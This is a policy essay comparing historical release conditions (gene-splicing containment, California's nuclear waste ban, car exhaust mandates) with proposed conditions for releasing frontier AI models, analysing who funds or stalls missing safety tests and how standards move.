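About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how gene-splicing research should proceed. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous should still wait. Besides secure laboratories, they wanted bacteria that would die if they escaped, but nobody had yet built a suitable strain.

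The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, P1 to P4, and three levels of bacterial weakness, EK1 to EK3. For example, copying random fragments of mouse DNA required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain. The head of the NIH had to certify each EK2 strain before anyone could use it for such work.

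The standard for EK2 was numerical. NIH's *Appendix I*, from a later edition of the guidelines, allows no more than one phage (a virus that carries DNA into bacteria) in 100 million to preserve the inserted DNA under laboratory conditions designed to represent the natural environment. The 1976 guidelines used the same figure for weakened bacteria.

By the 3/n rule, showing this requires testing 300 million bacteria and finding no survivors. That is easy, because a millilitre of culture can contain a billion. But biologists still had to assume that the test resembled real conditions in a human gut or a sewer.

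### From a promise to χ1776

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, set out to build the strain. He called it χ1776 because he was finishing it around the bicentennial of American independence. The bacterium could not make diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall that is scarce in the human gut. Without it, a growing cell should burst.

In the first attempts, some cells survived without a proper wall because a sticky coating held them together, so Curtiss's team had to remove their ability to make the coating. The team also made the strain sensitive to bile, which it would be exposed to in the gut.

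Bacteria can regain a lost ability by mutating again. A patent covering the strain, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, therefore recommends deleting genes or using two mutations that affect the same function. If each of two mutations reverses in one cell in ten million, independently of the other, both will reverse in only one cell in 100 trillion. Independence is a more plausible assumption for separate changes to a bacterium's DNA than for several versions of a program.

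The NIH certified χ1776 around the end of 1976, nearly two years after Asilomar. Researchers found it awkward to use because it grew slowly and needed careful handling. They also needed certified plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry a new gene into the cell. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

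Others found a way to avoid the strictest requirements. The guidelines were looser for synthetic genes, which are assembled from chemicals, than for genes taken from human cells. The start-up Genentech and its academic partners used synthetic genes to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978. A rival Harvard team, working with natural human DNA, had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England, where its experiment failed. The guidelines helped decide which method won, although nobody had designed them to do so.

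### The rules loosen

Curtiss was at first one of the most cautious biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine, he attended Asilomar, agreed to the moratorium and served on the NIH committee that evaluated the risks. He later concluded that experiments in K-12, the common laboratory type of *E. coli*, were harmless and that most did not need the safer strain he had built. He called for looser rules.

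Later evidence supported his view. In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria. The bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in the early 1980s. Today most research with K-12 is exempt, as UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines* explains.

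The biologists had a conflict of interest, since they wrote the rules, supplied the evidence for loosening them and benefited from the result. This troubled people outside the field. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, voted for a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments, then allowed them the following year with extra local rules. But the biologists' judgement about K-12 has held up well, as about fifty years of experiments with it have caused no known epidemic.

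Berg's letter had said the pause could end with either better evidence about the hazards or better containment. Containment came first, and evidence about the hazards later made much of it unnecessary. Developers might hope for the same result with AI, and a release condition could usefully allow for it by letting evidence of low risk replace a missing safety method. But the K-12 evidence came from testing the feared mechanism directly in mice, and there is no equally safe way to find out whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

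### California's nuclear condition

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have barred new nuclear power plants unless, among other things, a permanent method of waste disposal was available. The legislature had prepared milder laws that would take effect only if the proposition failed, so those laws came into force.

California's main condition on new nuclear plants concerns high-level waste, which includes used reactor fuel and stays dangerous for thousands of years. Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of this waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved that method. The law exempts the large reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, which were already under construction.

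Even a favourable finding would not lift the ban at once. The commission would have to report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house could reject it. If the commission then stood by its finding, the legislature would have another 100 days to overrule it by passing a law. Federal officials, state officials and state politicians therefore all have a chance to keep the ban in place.

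The condition requires an approved and demonstrated method. It does not require a permanent waste site to be open, though people often suppose it does. A working site would still be the most obvious demonstration.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the ban

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison challenged the law in 1978. They argued that Congress had given the federal government control over nuclear power, which left California no right to stop it. They won in the trial court, lost on appeal and lost again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

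The justices agreed with the companies that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state ban based on safety would be invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed new power stations and what kind made economic sense. California said its concern was economic. If reactors kept producing waste that had nowhere to go, their storage pools could fill up, and the owners might face unpredictable costs or have to shut them down. On waste disposal, the appeals court had described the state as concerned "not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence". The Supreme Court accepted California's economic explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons.

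That was generous to California, since the law grew out of a safety campaign. Two justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state could ban new reactors even for safety reasons. The economic argument was also sound, because nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the government had chosen a method. If Congress ever displaces state laws on AI safety, a state might make a similar argument about the economic costs of an untested model.

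The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had meanwhile taken the opposite approach. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it to stop licensing reactors until it determined that a disposal method existed. The NRC refused because it saw progress towards disposal and believed that temporary storage would be adequate in the meantime. In 1984 it expected a permanent site by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it moved the date to the first quarter of the 21st century, and in 2010 it said only that a site would be available "when necessary". A court rejected that decision in 2012. Two years later the NRC adopted a rule based on a study that also considered what would happen if no site ever opened.

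Both defaults were set while the same method was missing. California stopped building reactors, while the rest of the country could keep building them and accumulating waste. About 8,000 tonnes of used fuel had built up by the time of the Supreme Court's decision, and there are now about 95,000, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

### Why nobody has met the condition

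In 1982, Congress made the Department of Energy responsible for building a nuclear waste disposal site and required it to start taking waste by 1998. In 1987, Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Political and legal opposition has stalled the project (Larson 2026, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, Congressional Research Service). Customers of nuclear power paid billions of dollars in fees for disposal, so lack of money was not the original problem.

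By September 2025 the delay had cost the government $12.2 billion in payments to reactor owners whose waste it had failed to collect. That money comes from a general federal fund for court judgments rather than the Department of Energy's budget, so the department presumably has less reason to hurry. Opening Yucca Mountain would no longer be enough, because the country's used fuel already exceeds the site's legal limit of 70,000 tonnes by more than a third.

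Finland licensed the world's first permanent disposal site in October 2026, according to Joule Post, but had not opened it by November. A working site would be strong evidence that the technology exists, but it would not be enough to meet California's condition, because a US agency must also approve the method. California's Energy Commission has never made the required finding, and the NRC has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications.

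Those who could meet the condition have had little reason to do so for California's sake. Nevada gains nothing from new reactors in California and would have to keep the waste. In August 2026 its two senators prepared another bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, reports that the bill fits the White House's own plans. The administration has instead signed agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho about sites that could make, reprocess and dispose of nuclear fuel. None of these agreements yet provides an approved disposal method.

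The condition also gives opponents of nuclear power a second reason to fight any proposed waste disposal site, because blocking it keeps the ban in force. The national Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposed the proposed site at Yucca Mountain, and its California branch defends the state's ban on new reactors. These positions are consistent if the group believes that the site and new reactors are both dangerous. But supporters of new reactors cannot expect much help from such groups in finding a place for the waste.

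California imposed the ban and also challenged a project that could have helped end it. In late 2008 the state asked to take part in the licensing of Yucca Mountain and argued that the NRC could not approve the application as it stood. It objected that the Department of Energy had not properly studied the risks to Californian groundwater or of moving waste through the state. One of the lawyers on the filing worked for the Energy Commission, which would have to find that a disposal method existed before the ban could end. The filing took no position on whether Yucca Mountain was the right solution, and there is no evidence that the state wanted to prolong its ban, although its objections would have done so if they had succeeded.

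An AI law could create the same problem. If companies could release a model only after using a test that CAISI had approved, people who wanted no models released would have a reason to oppose CAISI's budget.

### Changing the law without meeting the condition

California legislators have recently tried to exempt small reactors from the condition. AB 305, introduced in January 2025, would have exempted small modular reactors, according to LegiList's *AB 305*. The bill covered reactors of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third of the output of one Diablo Canyon unit, and died in February 2026. Assemblyman James Gallagher's *AB 1757* proposed a narrower exemption for microreactors, but it failed to advance at a committee vote, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings.

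AB 2647 was more successful, but only after its supporters gave up its main purpose. The version Assemblymember Lisa Calderon filed in February 2026 could have exempted some reactor designs from the ban and in effect ended it, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). Legislators amended it to require a study of whether new reactors could help California reach its target of carbon-free electricity by 2045. It became law on 30 September, and the Energy Commission must finish the study by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026).

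The study addresses a lack of evidence that the ban helped to create. Calderon says state agencies left new reactors out of their 2021 clean electricity plans because the law prohibited them. Legislators therefore had little official evidence of what the state was giving up because of the ban. The new law expressly allows those agencies to evaluate nuclear power while the ban remains.

Supporters of the ban argue that its original reason still applies. In Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, says the country is "no closer to a responsible solution" than it was fifty years ago. But Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that legislators now worry much less about used fuel and more about clean energy. There will still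 be nowhere to put the waste, so if they repeal the ban, it will probably be because their priorities have changed.

Electricity companies also have less reason to want the condition met than they did in 1978. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped the state defend the law in the Supreme Court, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no Californian power company has shown "the slightest interest" in building more reactors at their current cost. If he is right, lifting the ban might not lead to any new plants. However, Southern California Edison, which sued to overturn the ban, supported the 2026 study.

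## Why standards move, and who funds or stalls the missing test

California has kept the same condition on new reactors for fifty years, but in most of the other cases somebody changed the standard, the deadline or the way of checking compliance.

| Condition | Judge | Default | Who paid for the method | Time to meet it | Did the standard move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus before superintelligence (2025 statement) | Not named | No development | Not assigned | Not in force | No, but signatories read it differently |
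| Adequate safeguards for more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic | Pause, until 2026 | Anthropic | 20 months for ASL-3; higher levels unmet | Yes, looser |
| CAISI evaluation before release (OpenAI blueprint, 2026) | CAISI tests, the developer decides | Release if CAISI is late | Mostly the government | Not law | Not yet written |
| Technical standards for high-risk AI (EU, 2024) | European Commission | Sale continues | Standards bodies and their experts' employers | Unfinished after three years | Start of duties moved 12 to 16 months |
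| No hormone residue in meat (US, 1962) | FDA | Existing approvals continue | Industry | Never; lasting ban in 1979 | In effect stricter, as tests improved |
| Virus tests for pig-cell trials (US, 1997) | FDA | No trials | Companies and public laboratories | Months for at least one company | Trials resumed with incomplete tests |
| Confirmatory trials for drugs approved early (US, 1992) | FDA | Sale continues | The drug's maker | Often years late | Yes, stricter from 2022 |
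| "Sufficient confidence" in autonomous weapons (US, 2012) | Defense Department | No use without approval or a waiver | Defense Department | No agreed method after 14 years | The president ordered a rewrite in 2026 |
| Validated cryptography (US, FIPS 140-3) | NIST and its Canadian partner | No federal use | Vendors | 19 months for OpenSSL's new algorithms | Some reviews became less thorough |
| Two certified exhaust devices (California, 1960) | State board | Cars sell without controls | Outside suppliers | Four years | Yes, stricter |
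| 90% cuts in car exhaust (US, 1970) | EPA and Congress | Fines after a fixed date | Carmakers and suppliers | About a decade | Yes, later and partly looser |
| A weakened bacterium (US, 1974) | NIH | Riskier experiments wait | Mostly public research funds | Two and a half years | Yes, looser from 1978 |
| Nuclear waste disposal (California, 1976) | State commission and a federal agency | No new reactors | Electricity customers | Unmet after 50 years | No |

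These cases are too few and too well known to show how often standards move in general. But the standards in them moved in both directions, so a change is not in itself a sign of weakness or bad faith.

### Five causes of a moving standard

Sometimes a standard becomes stricter without anyone rewriting it, because the instruments improve. When finer tests found hormone residues in beef that older tests had missed, the demand for "no residue" became harder to meet.

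An unstated standard can move without anyone noticing, as OpenAI's undisclosed "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra could have done. The federal government creates the same problem when it holds back models without stating its criteria, which *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes as a regular occurrence. *Check Before Launch*, from the US think tank Third Way, cites the government's export-control directive of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of "opaque and ad hoc governance". Developers cannot learn from such decisions what evidence would satisfy officials next time, so they have little idea which research to fund.

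The product can also change while the standard stays the same, as when engineers rewrote the software of the Air Force's AI-flown F-16 between flights. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting each evaluator's finding to one version of a system and to stated uses. An updated model would then need a new review, and its developer might complain of a moving target even though the developer's own update made the review necessary.

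A company that writes its own safety rule may change it under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Pausing alone might not have protected the public, but the change is not evidence that Anthropic's models had become safer.

Finally, a judge may learn that a test measures the wrong thing, as California did with an exhaust standard that did not cover nitrogen oxides. The state would have been foolish to keep that standard just to be consistent.

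### Telling a revision from a moved goalpost

Three questions help separate a legitimate revision from a moved goalpost: could the standard's author have foreseen the reason for it, who gains from it, and did the author make it before or after knowing the result?

A judge who knows the test results before choosing the rule for approval can choose a rule to fit them. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the judge chooses which test counts beforehand, the model has a 10% chance of approval. If a judge who wants to approve the model chooses after seeing all five results, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9^5), although no test has become easier.

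If whoever wrote a safety standard later changes it for a foreseeable reason, that counts against them, because they could have written an exception into the standard at the start. If they gain from the change, outsiders have reason to check the evidence themselves, but the gain does not prove bad faith.

| Change | Could the author foresee the reason? | Who gained? | Did the author know the result? |
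|---|---|---|---|
| California adds a limit on nitrogen oxides | Partly | The public | Yes |
| NIH relaxes its rules on K-12 bacteria | Yes, the 1974 letter allowed for new evidence | Biologists | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its deadline for defining ASL-4 tests | Yes | Anthropic | No, but the deadline was two months away |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Yes, rivals already existed in 2023 | Anthropic | No, but it expected difficulty |

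Judging by timing alone makes Anthropic's changes look better than California's, which seems wrong because the reasons for the changes differed. Learning something about the hazard, as California and the NIH had, is a good reason to change a rule. Anthropic had instead learned something about its own chances of complying, which is a bad reason, and it could see trouble ahead without waiting for a formal failure.

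Procedure can limit this kind of change. Khan notes that US agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before they rewrite binding rules. OpenAI's blueprint asks for institutions that update their standards but leaves out that process. ARI would go further by forbidding the regulator to accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle, while letting it relax technical requirements as safety science advanced. Such a rule would have let the NIH relax its precautions for K-12. But nobody can measure the safety margin for loss of control, so a regulator under pressure could claim that almost any relaxation leaves it unchanged.

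### When a company gains by paying for the test

Whether a company wants a test finished depends largely on what it may sell in the meantime. Suppose it can spend c on research that would bring the test forward by s months. If the law bars release until the test exists, and the product would earn V a month, the company gains

sV − c.

If the law allows release meanwhile, and the finished test will cost the company L a month in lost sales and extra work, then by funding the research it loses

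sL + c.

Suppose $60 million of research would bring the missing test six months sooner. A company that could earn $50 million a month from a product barred until the test exists would gain 6 × 50 − 60 = $240 million by funding the research. A company that already sells its product, and expects the test to cost it $10 million a month, would lose 6 × 10 + 60 = $120 million by funding it. It would profit from delaying the test by six months if arranging the delay cost less than $60 million.

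The company gains $240 million only if the product passes. If it thinks the chance of passing is only 20%, its expected gain is 0.2 × 300 − 60, or zero, and at worse odds it will not pay. When only very uncertain research could lift a ban, developers may judge that research a bad investment, even though the ban gives them a large reward for success.

Release with limits falls in between, and the missing test is worth funding only if the limits cost the company enough revenue. If the company can earn $35 million a month under the limits and $50 million without them, finishing the research six months early is worth 6 × 15 = $90 million, which is still more than the research costs. If the limits cost the company only $5 million a month, finishing early is worth $30 million, too little to cover the research.

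The model leaves out the quality of the test. An easy test lifts the ban just as a hard one does, probably costs less to develop, and gives the product a better chance of passing. So a ban can lead a company to fund the research while hoping it produces an easy test.

The cases fit the model fairly well. While pig-cell trials were on hold, companies helped develop virus tests, and at least one resumed its trials within months. Makers of drugs already on sale often let their confirmatory trials run years late. But developing a virus test is very different from running a large clinical trial, so the default may not explain the whole difference.

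### Rivals, newcomers and lawsuits

Rivals usually share the benefit of a new test. Suppose the research costs $600 million and five companies would each gain $300 million from it. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, yet none would pay for it alone.

Innovation may also lead to stricter rules. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that sets a standard, sees what companies invent and then revises the standard. A company that finds a cheap way to comply gives the regulator a reason to demand more, so it may prefer not to innovate. But a stricter standard can also hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself, which gives it a reason to innovate.

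The formula Puller gives for two competing sellers shows how this works. If k is a company's cost per unit, r is its rival's, and a and b describe demand, the company's profit is

(a − 2k + r)² ÷ 9b.

With a = 100, b = 1 and costs of 40 each, both companies earn 400. If a new standard raises the inventor's cost to 42 and its rival's to 50, the inventor earns (100 − 84 + 50)² ÷ 9 = 484 and the rival earns 196. The inventor has gained from a rule that raised its own costs. If the rival can copy the invention, both have costs of 42 and both earn about 374, less than before the rule.

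Companies therefore have most reason to invest when they can keep the result to themselves, but a safety test is most useful to the public if everyone can use it. Companies may also lobby for rules that suit them. According to Puller, Whirlpool developed more efficient refrigerators and then pressed for stricter efficiency standards. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of US health and safety standards, finds that companies sometimes supply scientific information to get stricter standards on their own products. A developer could sincerely support a compulsory AI test partly because it expects its rivals to do worse on it.

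A company already on the market may gain if newcomers have to wait for a test. If those competitors would take $20 million a month from its sales, a six-month delay saves it $120 million in sales. This helps to explain why the owner of Vancocin fought so hard over how to test generic copies. The companies with the most reason to fund such a test are those with nothing yet to sell, and they may have the least money.

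A test may also reveal harm that the company has already done. If the research has a 10% chance of exposing a fault in an earlier product that would cost $2 billion in lawsuits, the expected cost is $200 million, which would cut the $240 million gain to $40 million. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) accepts that companies could face liability if they disclosed records from AI systems in use, and says that some legal protection is probably necessary to give outside researchers access. Lawmakers should word that protection so that a company can't be sued for sharing the records, but can still be sued for the harm the records reveal.

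Opponents of a technology can also gain from delay. In California, for example, opponents of nuclear power gain whenever a waste site fails. A legislature that makes "no release" the default therefore shifts the incentive to stall from sellers to opponents.

### What research on technology-forcing rules has found

A technology-forcing rule requires a level of performance or a device that is not available when lawmakers write the rule. In *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, Miller and Solomon (2009) call California's early law on exhaust devices technology-following, because it required nothing until someone showed that the devices worked. They point out that this gave carmakers an incentive to hide their progress. The law also failed outside suppliers, many of whom left the field after 1964, saying the process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

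*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the technology-forcing federal deadlines of 1970 with another demand the government made of the same companies at about the same time. The Department of Transportation wanted cars to protect people in a crash without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. Its 1970 rule required this protection in the front seats by July 1973. Catalytic converters arrived with the 1975 models, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave conclude that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, not the cost and complexity of the two technologies.

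Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise the argument as one about credibility. They say carmakers were more likely to succeed in fighting the airbag rule than the exhaust limits, because the safety agency could delay its own rule, while delaying the exhaust limits took an Act of Congress. This overstates the contrast, because the EPA did grant one-year postponements of the exhaust limits, though it could not keep doing so indefinitely.

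Lee and colleagues also object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". Carmakers had introduced both converters and airbags by 1975, but that does not show they were equally ready for every car. With only two technologies to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of politics from those of engineering.

A rule can also lose credibility by being too severe. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, report Gerard and Lave's suggestion that doubt about whether the government would enforce the 1970 law may be why Chrysler, unlike General Motors and Ford, did not invest in research. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, argues that when a rule demands too much, companies can count on somebody to relieve them of it. A law that would shut down every frontier developer on a certain date might therefore produce less research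 than a milder law that developers expected the government to enforce.

Economists have also studied whether a regulator should commit to a standard in advance. Puller summarises an earlier model by Yao, in which an industry that chooses its research jointly invests too little if the regulator does not know what the industry could achieve. In Puller's own model, the companies compete, and a regulator free to revise its standard can get more innovation than one that has committed to it, because each company hopes for a standard that its rivals will struggle to meet.

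Much therefore depends on whether companies really compete in this research. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to restrict competition in cleaning diesel exhaust, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). But forbidding cooperation can leave regulators short of information. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* finds that the settlement of the 1969 smog case, which stopped American carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, created an "information vacuum". The EPA had to assess the technology itself when the companies asked for more time. AI developers that share safety research could avoid such a vacuum, but they might also agree, even tacitly, on how little is possible.

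Strict rules seem to have encouraged invention in the car industry. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) uses patents, technical papers and interviews to conclude that high standards played an important role in forcing new emission controls. Component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s, and carmakers gradually took the lead.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies*, a law-review article, finds delays and "at best partial success" in mandates for electric vehicles, digital television and new light bulbs. California's 1990 mandate would have required zero-emission vehicles to make up 10% of large carmakers' sales from 2003, but the state scaled it back. Yet Miller and Solomon credit the mandate with rapid progress in electric vehicles and with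 helping to bring hybrids to market sooner. They add that American carmakers attacked a less demanding California standard as unrealistically expensive until Honda announced in 1995 that it could meet the standard at reasonable cost. Ford then suggested that other companies probably could too.

*When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the US technology think tank ITIF, lists 12 conditions that make innovation more likely. Frontier AI has some of them, including competition, but is weaker on others, such as credible enforcement and a "target-rich" technological landscape, meaning one with many promising ways to comply. Gerard and Lave warned in 2005, in a passage that Kohler and colleagues quote, that "it is not possible to force invention".

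Car regulators could already measure exhaust, so they could tell whether a new device worked. AI regulators often lack such a measurement, and a release condition may require researchers to invent one as well as the safeguard itself. The research on cars is therefore better evidence for deadlines on safeguards that testers can already measure, such as filters against misuse, than for deadlines on a test of loss of control.

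### What happens to research that companies fund

The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, finds that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

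Sponsored studies were similar to the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment, so poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Companies may sponsor trials mainly when they expect success, which would produce some of the gap without any distortion. They can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same one. Such a trial can be sound and still not show whether a rival's drug is better.

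Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask. The same article describes food-industry projects on health, 40% of which looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the research in top journals had disclosable industry ties, most of which went undisclosed. Research with such ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. These correlations don't prove that funding changed what researchers studied, because companies may seek out researchers who already prefer other topics.

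For AI the pattern is less clear. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, which most release conditions depend on. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, in areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial motives probably don't fully explain it. Lack of access may also contribute, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. A law that allowed release on condition of later study would have to open those records.

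### Remedies and their weaknesses

Writing the criteria in advance makes it harder to adjust the pass mark to suit the result. This worked for gene splicing, where biologists knew the pass mark before the NIH certified a strain. The main weakness is that whoever writes the criteria may know little about the hazard and choose the wrong measure, as California did with its first exhaust standard. A scheduled review can correct this if the rule also defines what kind of evidence would justify a change.

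A levy addresses the problem of rivals sharing the benefit. Charging each of the five companies $120 million would pay for the $600 million test in the example and leave each company $180 million better off. US makers of generic drugs already fund research on missing tests in roughly this way. CAISI has about $15 million this year, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a third of that comes from a loan. An annual levy of $20 million on each of five frontier developers would raise nearly seven times as much. But money does not guarantee a result. Customers of American nuclear power paid billions for a waste site that never opened. The body that distributes the money also has great influence over which methods survive, and Khan warns that it could quietly favour approaches that suit industry.

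If outside suppliers can seek certification, the regulated companies can't block progress by doing nothing. California's experience in 1964 is strong evidence for this, and the later patent research supports it. The weakness is that outsiders may win the certificate and still earn nothing. An AI law could avoid that by paying for an accepted test method whether or not developers like it. Outsiders would also need access to the models. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details from evaluators and demanded results in very little time.

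Final dates limit how much anyone can gain by stalling, but legislators can postpone them. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes how, after the 1970 law, polluters missed standards, deadlines were postponed and court disputes delayed enforcement. Interim requirements, like those for cars in 1973, partly solve this problem because a company that wins more time must still meet them.

A statutory fallback rule sets in advance what happens if the regulator is late. No country has tried one for frontier models, so there is little evidence on which rule works best for AI. Khan objects to OpenAI's proposal because its "failure mode is automatic permission", so the evaluation would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. ARI suggests the opposite for disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate, with development or deployment stopping until the dispute is resolved. For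 emergencies, its blueprint also puts pressure on the government, because an order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless officials had asked a court to extend it, and would lapse later if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Under any fallback, one side will prefer the fallback to a decision and may try to delay the regulator. The regulator may also decide too hastily if it fears the fallback.

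Independent judges can keep the regulated party from deciding whether it has passed. Interest in private verifiers is growing quickly. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations become officially recognised as independent verifiers, though it does not require developers to use one. An Illinois law requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing who carries it out.

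*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes restricting the other work auditors do for the companies they audit and requiring a cooling-off period before staff move between auditor and client. It also notes that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the five or so frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get about 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other clients or public money to stay below those thresholds.

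ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only for risks where enough qualified ones exist. At first, each developer would face two examinations, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer had chosen. Later, the government would assign the second verifier and continue to do some examinations itself. Comparing the two sets of findings would help expose a lenient verifier. But if both examiners used the same method and it missed the danger, the comparison would not reveal the flaw, so even a fully independent examiner depends on someone having funded good research into the test.
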